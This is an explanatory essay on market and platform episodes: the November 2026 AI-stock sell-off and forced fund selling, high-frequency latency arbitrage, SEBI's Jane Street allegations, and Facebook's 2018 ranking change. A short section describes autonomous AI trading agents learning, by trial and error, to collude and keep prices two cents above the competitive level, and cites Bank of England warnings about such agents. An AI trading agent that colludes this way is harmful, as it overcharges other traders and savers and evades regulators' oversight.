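On 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 5.5%. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost 9.3%, and its rival AMD lost 17.3%. According to AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), most US shares had been rising that morning.

This was not a flash crash, because prices did not rebound quickly. The S&P 500 rose only 0.3% the next day (AP, *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off*, 2026). US shares fell heavily again on 19 November, which *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (ABC News, 2026) attributed to "worries their boom may be over". By the end of that week, the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its peak (Kawa, *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*, 2026).

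Investors had reasons to sell that were unrelated to trading software. Borrowing had become expensive, which could slow the construction of AI data centers, and critics had been calling AI shares a bubble for months. Two days before prices fell, Democrats had won widely in the US midterm elections, and investors thought state governments might pause construction. The influence that crossed between domains that week went from politics into the market.

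Some funds, however, had to sell regardless of what their managers thought about AI. A leveraged fund promises a multiple of each day's return on a share or an index. Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund that promises twice the daily return on Nvidia shares. The fund borrows or uses derivatives to hold $200 million of exposure. If Nvidia falls 10%, the exposure shrinks to $180 million and the investors' money to $80 million. Twice $80 million is $160 million, so the fund must sell $20 million of exposure before the next day.

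For a fund with assets A, a multiple L and a daily return r on the underlying share, the required trade is

A × L × (L − 1) × r,

where a negative answer is a sale. A fund that triples the return must sell three times as much as one of the same size that doubles it. Funds that bet against the market (L = −1) also have to sell after a fall, and by as much as the doubling fund, because their bet has become too small for their assets.

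Volatility-control funds sell shares when markets become more volatile, to keep the size of their own ups and downs steady. A simple version divides its target volatility by recently measured volatility to set the proportion of its money held in shares. With a target of 10% and a measurement of 12.5%, the fund keeps 80% in shares. If the measurement rises to 20%, it keeps only 50%, so a $1 billion fund would sell about $300 million of shares. Because the measurement usually covers several weeks, these sales can continue for days after a fall.

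Morgan Stanley estimated that leveraged exchange-traded funds had to sell $57 billion of US shares on 5 November, the most since the data begin in 2007, according to *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The estimate excludes volatility-control funds and does not show how much of the 4.4% fall the sales caused. Working that out would require knowing how far prices drop for each extra billion dollars of selling on such a day, and how many traders had sold early because they expected the funds' sales.

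Still, mechanical selling fairly clearly made the fall worse without starting it. In the formula, the trade is zero when the return is zero, so leveraged funds sell only after something else has pushed prices down. People were selling too. According to Morgan Stanley's figures, hedge funds made one of their five largest one-day cuts in net leverage (roughly, how heavily they bet on rising prices) since 2010, and individual investors sold more in the first 90 minutes than on all but one day since 2016. Individuals were buying again by the last ten minutes, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026).

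Worries about AI spending explain the decline better than forced sales by volatility-control funds, though those sales may have prolonged it a little. The worries probably also explain why share indexes in Tokyo and Seoul dropped 6% the next day, while Germany's, which contains fewer AI companies, lost 1.9%. If forced sales had been the main cause, prices should have recovered once the funds had finished selling, but two weeks later they were lower.

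The rules written after 2010 were not designed to stop a fall like this. A share can lose 17% in a day without leaving its moving price band if it falls gradually enough. Halting trading would only have delayed the fall, because investors had changed their minds about what the companies were worth.

### Trading agents that learn

The software that rebalances a leveraged fund follows a rule that a person wrote, and other traders can predict its trades. An AI trading agent might instead learn its strategy from experience, and then even its owner may not know how it will behave in a crisis.

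Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that looks for threats to the financial system, warned in November 2026 that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify market volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had already discussed whether AI models could endanger financial stability in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). His 2026 warning was about what such agents could do, so it is compatible with his 2025 statement about what the Bank could see happening.

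The same parliamentary committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). In her speech *Agents of change* that June, she said central banks had to stop the next technological surprise from becoming a test of financial stability.

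Two agents could learn to collude by trial and error, without communicating or being programmed to cooperate. Suppose both sell a share worth $10.00, and buyers want 1,000 shares each minute from whichever agent is cheaper. If both charge $10.03, they split the customers and earn $15 each per minute. If one drops to $10.02, it gets every customer and earns $20. But if the other then charges $10.01 and the first has to match it, each earns only $5. The agent that cut its price first gains $5 for one minute, then earns $10 less than it originally did every minute until prices go back up. After enough rounds, both may learn to stay at $10.03.

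In practice, a third firm could offer $10.01 and take all the business, so the arrangement should be harder to sustain when many firms compete. But some important markets have few large competitors. The U.S. Department of the Treasury found that on the day of the 2014 Treasury swing, ten firms accounted for more than 90% of principal trading firms' trading in the bonds themselves.

A circuit breaker would not catch this kind of collusion, because the agents could charge everyone two cents too much for years without causing a sudden price move. Regulators would have to detect it from trading records, which are not always good enough. The BIS could not rule out market abuse in the 2016 sterling crash, because its data were incomplete and did not identify the traders.

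## High-frequency trading's everyday effects on companies and savers

High-frequency trading can also affect people outside the financial markets on days without a crash or rule-breaking. Each effect is small, but it happens every trading day and could add up.

### How share prices reach the rest of the economy

A company that raises money by selling new shares has to sell more of them when its share price is lower. If it needs $100 million and its shares trade at $50, it must issue 2 million shares. At $40 it must issue 2.5 million, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Investors pay less for a share when they want a higher return for holding it. Economists call that required return the company's cost of equity. The cost of equity and the cost of borrowing together make up the cost of capital.

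Most companies rarely issue shares, but the cost of capital also influences what they build. A company should build a factory that would earn 9% a year if it thinks its investors require 8%, but not if it thinks they require 10%. In *Firms' Perceived Cost of Capital*, Gormsen and Huber (2024) found that firms that believe their cost of capital is higher invest less.

Managers also learn from share prices. If a company announces plans to buy a rival and its shares fall 10%, its managers may reconsider, because investors might have noticed a problem the managers missed. This works only if some investors research companies.

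Finally, savers pay to trade, mostly through pension and mutual funds. The lowest price sellers are asking for a share is always slightly above the highest price buyers are offering, and the gap is called the spread. A fund that buys 100,000 shares at $20.02 and sells them at $20.00 loses $2,000 to the spread.

### The race for out-of-date prices

Suppose a small dealer is offering to sell 1,000 shares in a British company at £10.00 each. The price of a share index future jumps, and the shares are now worth £10.02. Everyone can see this, and the dealer's computer sends the exchange a message to cancel the offer. But two HFT firms with faster connections each send an order to buy at £10.00. The exchange handles messages one at a time. The first firm's order arrives seven millionths of a second before the second's and gets all the shares, for a profit of £20. The second firm's order fails,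 as does the dealer's cancellation, which arrives last.

This is called latency arbitrage. The dealer lost £20 even though it hadn't misjudged the company. If this happens on one in twenty of its trades, it has to earn about £1 more on each of the other nineteen to cover the loss, so it widens its spread. Through the wider spread, a pension fund that has never tried to trade quickly pays part of the cost.

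Ordinary market records don't show these races because they leave out the losers' failed messages. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used records that include those messages, which the FCA had used its legal powers to get from the London Stock Exchange. The records cover 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages about shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same price at almost the same moment and some succeeded while others failed.

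The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived second, but random delays inside the exchange's computers put it first. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

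The average race was worth about £2. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that the races add a cost of about 0.5 basis points to all other trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They think ordinary households can ignore this when saving for retirement. But a fund that trades £1 billion of shares loses about £50,000. They also estimated that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets. The $5 billion is much less certain than the London figures because it extrapolates from nine weeks in one country. Their alternative assumptions give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

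Firms spend part of this money on getting faster, using microwave links between cities and computers placed next to the exchanges' own. If both firms in the example halve their delays, the prize is still £20 and one of them still loses, so most of that spending benefits nobody else.

The researchers would prefer to fix this by changing how exchanges process orders. An exchange could collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then hold an auction. The two fast firms would have to outbid each other, and the dealer would get close to £10.02. Firms could still trade by computer, but being a few millionths of a second faster would no longer be worth much.

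### Evidence that fast trading makes shares cheaper to trade

Electronic trading has also saved investors a lot of money. In the 1990s, people on trading floors still handled most trades. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill are critics of the speed race, but they conclude that the move to computers clearly reduced trading costs overall. Most of the improvement seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second, so it is hard to tell how much HFT contributed and how much came from computers in general.

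HFT should help because a fast dealer could have cancelled the £10.00 offer in time, and so can quote a narrower spread than a slow one. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld linked algorithmic trading to narrower spreads in a 2011 study, and many later studies of other markets also found that it improved liquidity.

More recent work distinguishes between HFT firms' use of speed to offer prices and their use of it to trade at prices others offer. This is difficult because public records don't identify HFT firms. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) used Nasdaq data that does identify them, covering 120 shares in 2009, to train a model that predicts the amount of each kind of HFT from 24 public measures, such as the number of trades. They then applied the model to 8,314 US shares from 2010 to 2023.

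Researchers found that spreads were 28% lower for each standard-deviation increase (roughly, the typical difference between one observation and the average) in HFT that offers prices, and 38% higher for each such increase in HFT that takes prices. Spreads widened sharply when Covid-19 hit the markets, but the link between price-offering HFT and lower spreads became 28% stronger. That is more reassuring than the 2010 crash, when many fast firms stopped buying within minutes.

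In July 2017, the American exchange NYSE Amex also slowed everyone down, adding a delay of 700 millionths of a second to each round trip between a trader and the exchange. The delay slowed helpful firms as well as harmful ones. According to Ibikunle and colleagues, price-taking HFT in the exchange's shares fell by 2.8% and price-offering HFT by 4.6%. Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam found that spreads there widened and liquidity fell, whereas trading should have become cheaper if HFT mostly harmed other investors.

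Market rules can also push fast firms towards taking prices. In China, someone who buys a share generally can't resell it until the next day, which makes it hard for a firm to buy and sell all day while holding very little. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the Shenzhen exchange, where congestion at the opening delays data about some shares more than others. It compared shares whose data was still delayed with shares whose data had caught up. Faster data led to more HFT, larger short-term price swings, more frequent wide spreads and a greater risk that slow traders would deal at out-of-date prices. It also made prices modestly more accurate.

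### Does it discourage research?

Suppose an investor spends $50,000 finding out that a retailer's sales are much better than people think, and then buys its shares gradually. Fast programs may detect the buying, buy too and push the price up. If the investor makes only $40,000 on the shares, she probably won't do the research next time. Other people would then learn about a retailer's strong sales only when it publishes its results.

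Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, tested whether algorithmic trading reduces how much investors find out before a company's announcement. He used 54,879 stock-quarters of US data, where a stock-quarter is one company's shares over three months. He measured the proportion of a price change that occurs around the announcement. If a share rises 10% over the month ending the day after an announcement, and 4 points of that come in the last three days, the proportion is 0.4. If investors had done more research beforehand, more of the rise would have come earlier. Weller found that the amount of information in prices fell by 9% to 13% for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading. Such trading can still get news into prices faster once it is published, even if investors find out less beforehand.

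Ibikunle and colleagues repeated the test with their two kinds of HFT. A one-standard-deviation increase in price-taking HFT was associated with 18% less information gathering, while the same increase in price-offering HFT was associated with 9% more. They argue that Weller's measures of algorithmic trading mostly captured price-taking HFT.

I'm less convinced by this contrast than by the general finding that price-taking can discourage research. Neither study was an experiment. Both used a share's earlier price as an instrument, meaning something that changes the amount of fast trading but should affect research in no other way. In the newer study, a higher share price goes with more price-taking HFT and less price-offering HFT. If high-priced shares then have less research for any reason, the method will show price-taking HFT reducing research and price-offering HFT increasing it. The opposite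 signs follow from the method, so they are not separate evidence that the two kinds have opposite effects.

Studies also disagree about what managers do with the information. Yan (2019), in a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, found that algorithmic trading makes companies' investment less responsive to their share prices, and that their operating performance later gets worse. Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev (2022), in *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-to-Price Sensitivity*, found that it encourages people to produce new information and makes investment more responsive. The results may differ because each sample had a different mix of price-taking and price-offering, but many other differences between the studies might also explain it.

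### Financing costs and investment

According to *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (International Banker, 2026), high-frequency trading affects companies' financing costs and investment decisions, but the effects vary. Gbenga Ibikunle, the Edinburgh finance professor who wrote the article, also co-wrote the main study of financing costs.

That study, *The speed premium* (Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues, 2025), examines the effects of two upgrades at Nasdaq. In 2005 the exchange began letting traders put their computers next to its own, and in 2010 it started processing orders faster. The researchers paired Nasdaq companies with similar ones on the New York Stock Exchange (688 pairs for the first upgrade and 660 for the second) and compared them from a year before each upgrade to a year after.

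They estimated each company's cost of equity partly from its beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market. If the market falls 10%, a share with a beta of 0.5 typically falls 5%. In the simpler of their two models,

cost of equity = safe return + beta × (expected market return − safe return).

If government bonds pay 4% and investors expect 9% from the market, a company with a beta of 0.5 has a cost of equity of 6.5%. At a beta of 0.6 it is 7%.

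After the 2010 upgrade, the cost of equity of Nasdaq companies rose by about 4.1% in the simpler model and 7.5% in the other, relative to the companies they were paired with. These increases are proportional, so a 4.1% rise takes a quarterly cost of 3.4% to a little under 3.6%. The 2005 result is weaker because the rise is significant in only one of the two models.

The effects differed widely between companies. The increase came from companies with betas below 1, whose betas rose by about 17% after the 2010 upgrade. The researchers attribute this to HFT programs that monitor thousands of shares at once, so that news about the whole market now affects the prices of shares that used to react slowly. They found that HFT lowered the cost of equity for roughly the most liquid 30% of shares, but the saving looks small. Adding up their estimates for 2010 gives a net fall of 0.01 to 0.12 percentage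 points a quarter for these companies, compared with a rise of 0.16 to 0.38 points for the rest.

The result could partly reflect how the researchers measured beta. Suppose the market rises 1% on Monday, and a rarely traded share rises 0.5% that day and 0.5% on Tuesday. Its beta in daily data is about 0.5, although over a week it moves one for one with the market. If fast traders make it react fully on Monday, its measured beta doubles, but someone who holds it for ten years bears the same risk as before. The effect is strongest in illiquid shares with low betas, where this measurement problem would be worst. The 2010 upgrade also came in the same quarter as the Flash Crash, and the comparison removes the crash's influence only if it affected both exchanges' shares equally.

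The researchers found a similar pattern in Hong Kong after a 2014 upgrade, when they compared 378 companies there with 378 in Shanghai. This helps rule out an explanation specific to Nasdaq, but the comparison is rougher because, even after matching, the Hong Kong companies' cost of equity started more than four percentage points below the Shanghai companies'.

They have since looked at investment too. After the 2010 upgrade, companies with low betas invested less, and the most liquid companies invested relatively more. If managers use beta to decide which projects are worthwhile, a misleading beta could cause these changes in investment even if the risk to shareholders stayed the same.

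### Further than a crash?

These everyday effects probably reach more people than the 2010 crash did. The crash reversed within half an hour, and no one has shown that it stopped a company from building anything. A higher cost of equity can last for years and apply to every project a company considers. If the Nasdaq estimates are even half right, faster trading has changed what some companies build. Wider reach doesn't necessarily mean more harm, though, because savers probably gain more from electronic trading than they lose to the races.

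An HFT firm may make a factory harder to justify, but the company still decides whether to build it, and the HFT firm probably doesn't know it was ever proposed. HFT firms come closest to influencing decisions elsewhere through politics. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill point out that firms that profit from the speed race have a strong incentive to keep the present rules. In 2016 the head of an HFT lobby group called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of link between business and politics, but an incentive to lobby is weak evidence that lobbying worked.

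Correction is much slower than in a crash because no sudden price move triggers a circuit breaker. Measuring the London races required data that a regulator had to demand, and the first version of the study came out more than four years after the trades. In 2021, regulators still had not agreed on what to do about the races, if anything. Exchanges and regulators can change the rules, but doing so can make trading more expensive, as the Amex delay did.

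## Jane Street's trading in Indian index options

On 3 July 2025, India's stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused Jane Street, an American trading firm, of moving the prices of bank shares to profit from a much larger bet in the options market. SEBI alleges that Jane Street deliberately used one market to move another, whereas trouble spread between markets in the 2010 Flash Crash without anyone intending it. SEBI barred four of the group's companies from trading in India and said it would seize $570 million in what it called unlawful gains, according to Fortune (2025).

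Jane Street denies manipulation, and SEBI has made no final finding. Its case is in a 105-page interim order, which the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) sent to its members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). (A dollar bought about 85 rupees at the time, and the dollar figures below use that rate.)

### Why moving the shares could pay

The Bank Nifty is an index of 12 Indian bank shares. An option on it pays out according to where the index closes on the day the option expires. A call with a strike of 47,000 pays ₹1 for every point the index closes above 47,000, and a put with the same strike pays ₹1 for every point below. The buyer pays a premium up front and can't lose more than that. Someone who buys the put and sells the call gains when the index falls and loses when it rises, much as if they had sold the shares short.

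Options close to expiry give a lot of exposure for very little money. In SEBI's example, a trader can pay ₹1 for options that gain and lose about as much as a share costing ₹100. This is partly why they are so popular. On 17 January 2024, about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, while 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks in the index. Measured by exposure, options turnover was 353 times turnover in the index's 12 shares. The gap is much smaller when measured by the money that changes hands, because premiums are so small, but exposure determines how much a trader can gain by moving the index.

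Moving the index means trading the shares or futures on them, and the cost depends on how much of that trading is necessary. The profit depends on the size of the option bet, and the options market can absorb a much bigger one. Suppose a trader buys shares worth S and loses a fraction c of that by buying high and selling low. Meanwhile, the trader uses options to sell exposure worth O, at an index level that the share purchases have raised by a fraction m. The plan makes money if

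m × O > c × S.

If the trader buys $500 million of shares and loses 1% on them, the trader loses $5 million. With an option bet of $4 billion, the trader breaks even if the index is just 0.125% too high.

### 17 January 2024

SEBI examined this day in the most detail. HDFC Bank had announced disappointing results the evening before, and the Bank Nifty opened at 46,574, more than 3% below its previous close. A set of weekly options was due to expire that afternoon.

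According to SEBI's order, Jane Street started buying within seconds of the opening. In eight minutes it bought $67 million of shares and futures in the six largest banks, and the index rose by about 600 points. Over the same eight minutes it used options to build a bet of about $1 billion against the index. It kept doing both until 11:47. For most of the banks, its purchases were between 15% and 25% of all trading. It spent the afternoon selling.

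| | Bank shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought $510 million | Added $3.8 billion to its bet against the index |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold $630 million, including some index futures | Closed part of the bet and let the rest expire |
| Result for the day | Lost $7 million | Gained $86 million |

The morning rise in the index made it more profitable to bet on a fall. At 9:22, with the index at about 47,177, the put with a strike of 47,000 cost ₹122 and the call ₹308. Just before the close, the put was worth ₹936 and the call almost nothing. A trader who bought the put and sold the call at 9:22 made about ₹1,120. The same trade made with the index at its opening level would have earned a little over ₹500.

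This doesn't tell us how much of the rise Jane Street caused. SEBI tried to measure it by comparing the price of each trade with the price of the one before and crediting the difference to Jane Street or to everyone else. By this count, Jane Street's purchases pushed ICICI Bank's share price up by ₹1,653 during the morning and other people's trades pushed it down by ₹1,659, even though the share never cost more than ₹1,008. If Jane Street buys at ₹1,000.05 and someone else then sells at ₹1,000.00, and this happens a hundred times, Jane Street is credited with raising the price by ₹5, although the price hasn't changed. The count is good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but poor evidence of where the index would have been without Jane Street.

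SEBI's case may not need a large effect, though. Jane Street lost $7 million on the shares and futures and added $3.8 billion to its option bet. It would have recovered that loss if its buying had raised the index by only 0.19%, or about 90 points. Even so, much of the $86 million could have come from correctly guessing that bank shares would fall after bad results.

SEBI says it found the same pattern on 14 other days. Over all 15 days, Jane Street gained about $460 million on options and lost about $23 million on the shares and futures. However, SEBI started its search from the 30 days on which Jane Street had made the most money from Bank Nifty options. If the firm traded the same way on other days and lost money, those days would not be in the sample.

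SEBI alleges that on three more days Jane Street used a simpler method, trading heavily near the end of the session to push the index towards a closing level that benefited its options positions.

### Jane Street's reply

Jane Street argues that this was ordinary arbitrage. After a sharp fall, many people might buy calls because they hope for a rebound. Their demand could raise option prices until they imply an index of 47,200, while the bank shares add up to 47,000. An arbitrageur could then sell the index through options, buy the shares, and gain 200 points whatever the index does next. When the options expire, the arbitrageur no longer needs the shares and sells them. Buying in the morning and selling in the afternoon is therefore not suspicious in itself.

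In August 2024, Jane Street told SEBI that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta". Delta is how much an option's value changes when the index moves by one point. A firm that has sold calls can offset their delta by buying shares. Banks hedged sterling options in a similar way in 2016.

The sizes of Jane Street's trades are hard to reconcile with pure arbitrage, in which the two sides are about equal. Its purchases covered only about a seventh of what it added to its option bet, though it may have been unable to buy more because it already accounted for much of the trading in most of these shares. Its later sales are harder to explain because they increased its exposure to the index, when a hedge should have reduced it. By SEBI's figures, Jane Street had been selling its shares and futures since 11:49 a.m., yet its bet against the index kept growing until about 1:53 p.m., when it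 reached $5.5 billion.

Jane Street took the dispute to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI's decisions. It told the tribunal that examinations by the exchange and by SEBI itself had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, September 2026). It repeated its denial in October (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026).

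The firm also wants more trading records, including details of who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd" and accused Jane Street of trying to delay the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal finished hearing this argument on 21 October 2026 and reserved its decision. SEBI said then that it was still investigating. More than 15 months after the order, nobody had ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

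### Losses among individual traders

SEBI alleges that the scheme misled small investors, who saw the index rise without knowing why. In a SEBI study, *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, Patankar and Rath (2026) found that 87.7% of individuals who traded Indian equity derivatives lost money in the year to March 2026. Together they lost about $11 billion after costs, or about $1,400 per trader. Among those whose income SEBI knew, about three-quarters had declared less than $6,000 a year. More than a third of the people who traded in the two years to March 2026 owned no shares at the end of that period, so changes in bank share prices can affect people who own no shares.

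Only a small part of these losses could have come from the alleged scheme. SEBI alleges that Jane Street unlawfully gained $570 million between January 2023 and March 2025. Tiwari, a journalist at Business Standard, reported SEBI estimates that individuals lost a net total of about $21 billion in the last two financial years of that period. Even if all the alleged gains came from individuals, they would equal less than 3% of those losses. The alleged gains are also only about 13% of the $4.3 billion that Jane Street made in India over the period, and SEBI has not accused the firm of earning the rest unlawfully.

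Trading firms that use algorithms gained far more than that in total. In the year to March 2026, individuals lost $8.5 billion before costs, while firms trading with their own money made $5.2 billion and foreign investors made $1.6 billion. Patankar and Rath found that 99% of these profits went to "algo entities". Together, the two groups' profits equal about 80% of individuals' losses.

The data don't show that algorithms took 80% of the money. A firm counts as an algo entity if it placed a single algorithmic order during the year, so the label also covers profits from trades that people chose and entered themselves. The data also don't show who lost to whom, and they can't separate profits from speed, better forecasts or manipulation. About 15% of individuals have the same label, some only because their broker's software closed their positions, and individuals with the label lost about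 $6 billion over two years.

Most individuals would probably have lost money even without Jane Street in the market. They paid almost $3 billion in trading costs in the year to March 2026, more than a quarter of their net loss. SEBI barred the firm for part of that year, and seven in eight individuals still lost money. European regulators found similar loss rates, with 74% to 89% of accounts losing money on contracts for difference, another way to bet on prices with little money down.

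### Warnings and new rules

SEBI made its main rule changes before it acted against Jane Street, and largely to reduce speculation. Between November 2024 and April 2025, it let each exchange offer weekly options on only one index, raised the minimum contract size to about $18,000, made buyers pay the whole premium up front and required more collateral from option sellers on expiry day. SEBI said a further circular, in May 2025, was meant partly to improve oversight of manipulation risk in index options.

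Trading in index options fell by 17% at first, but by March 2026 average daily turnover was 87% higher than in November 2024. The share of trading that was in options expiring that day fell from 70% to 59% in a year, which should slightly reduce the incentive to push the index at the close. Patankar and Rath caution that they can't attribute these changes to the rules, and the government also raised the tax on derivatives trades in October 2024.

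In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the exchange told Jane Street to stop taking such large positions and to avoid the pattern of trading that worried it. SEBI alleges that, despite this warning, the firm bought about $870 million of futures on 15 May in the last two hours before options on the Nifty, a broader index, expired, while it held options that would gain from a rise.

The July order had more force. Jane Street put the disputed $570 million into an escrow account, where SEBI has a claim on it, and SEBI then lifted the trading ban. A separate instruction not to engage in fraudulent trading stayed in place, according to SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). But the ban came almost 18 months after the trading of 17 January 2024, and concern about the method continued. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related Indian firms of using futures trades to distort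 share prices and profit from options (The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026)).

### Whether control crossed

If SEBI is right, Jane Street had some control over the options market as well as an effect on it. The index's closing level determines what every expiring option pays, so a firm that can shift that level partly determines how much money passes between more than a million traders.

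This control would have lasted only while Jane Street kept trading, and would have cost the firm money each time. It would have given the firm no power over the rules or over whether anyone else traded. The two markets are also closely linked, because a formula ties option payouts to share prices and SEBI regulates both. Jane Street could have kept the profits after the control ended, but SEBI was able to freeze a sum equal to all the gains it disputes.

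Software presumably carried out much of the trading, since Jane Street made more than 34,000 purchases of ICICI Bank shares alone in about two hours on 17 January. But SEBI's accusation concerns a strategy that people designed, not a program that spread from one market to another on its own. SEBI learned of the strategy from news reports that Jane Street had sued Millennium, a rival firm, for allegedly using Jane Street's secret strategies in Indian options.

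## Facebook's feed and politics, 2018 to 2020

In January 2018, Facebook changed its recommender system to favour posts that people were likely to comment on and share, because it wanted friends and family to talk to each other more. Political parties in several countries responded by attacking their opponents more often, according to internal documents that later leaked. But when researchers gave some American users a feed without this ranking in 2020, those users' political attitudes did not measurably change.

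Both findings could be right, because the documents describe how a feed affects the people who write posts, while the experiments tested how it affects the people who read them.

### How the feed scored posts

A platform can't know in advance how someone will respond to a post, so its software predicts the chance of each possible response and gives each response a weight. A simple ranking score adds these up:

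score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is the predicted chance of a response, such as a like or a comment, and w is the weight of that response. The highest-scoring posts go at the top of the feed.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents, reported the point system Facebook used to measure "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers to the total, depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

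Suppose a local party can post either a photo of a new playground or an attack on the mayor, and the software predicts these responses from every 1,000 people who see each post:

| | Likes | Emoji reactions | Comments | Score from likes alone | Score with the 2018 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 100 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 180 |
| Attack on the mayor | 30 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 580 |

The playground post gets far more likes, but the attack post scores more than three times as much under the 2018 points. Most of the attack post's score comes from comments, many of which could be from people who think the post is unfair. The real system was more complicated and, for example, gave an extra boost to posts that people were likely to keep resharing or commenting on as they passed between users.

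Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said research had shown that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. The company also had a commercial reason for the change, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. After the change, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before.

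### What the parties told Facebook

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote an internal report on what political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks but that "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

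Publishers noticed the same incentive. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones going viral. A post about things that white people are "guilty of saying" got 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed for writing it, while BuzzFeed had trouble getting readers for its articles about animals and self-care.

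The documents are good evidence that parties and publishers complained, but weaker evidence that the new ranking made politics more negative. The Polish figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party might rather blame an algorithm than admit that it chose to be more negative. BuzzFeed also had a reason to dislike the change, because it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers had little reason to exaggerate a problem their employer had caused, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts.

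The effects of the change are also hard to separate from those of other events. Hagey and Horwitz cite an estimate that insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. But those months followed clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would probably have made people angrier under any ranking system. In response to the article, Facebook's spokesman said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

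Other data support parts of the parties' account. *Keep them engaged!*, a study of 9,703 posts by 68 parties in 12 European countries around the 2019 European elections, found that users were more likely to engage with negative and populist posts. Parties therefore had an incentive to attack, although data from 2019 can't show whether they had it before 2018. But *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative political posts by news organisations in six countries got about 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments than their other political posts. This may be because bad news, such as poor unemployment figures, gives people less to argue about than an insult does.

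Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, examined posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. In the year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher than earlier trends predicted, but the number of political posts was almost the same as predicted. If 18 of every 100 posts would otherwise have been political, the average over the decade they studied, then about 13 of the other 82 disappeared and the political share rose to about 21%.

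The researchers conclude that the new ranking filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data record what pages published, and Facebook's ranking doesn't delete posts. A simpler explanation is that non-political pages posted less, perhaps because fewer people were seeing their posts. In that case, publishers would still be adapting to the feed. The study measured the amount of political content but not its hostility, so it can't confirm the Polish party's claim.

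Local Republican parties' posts in the United States began to get more engagement towards the end of 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. But Facebook had announced its algorithm change in January, and the researchers said they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

### The chronological feed experiment

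Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook's owner, now Meta, agreed to run experiments with a team of academics. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta did not pay them and could not block the results. Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

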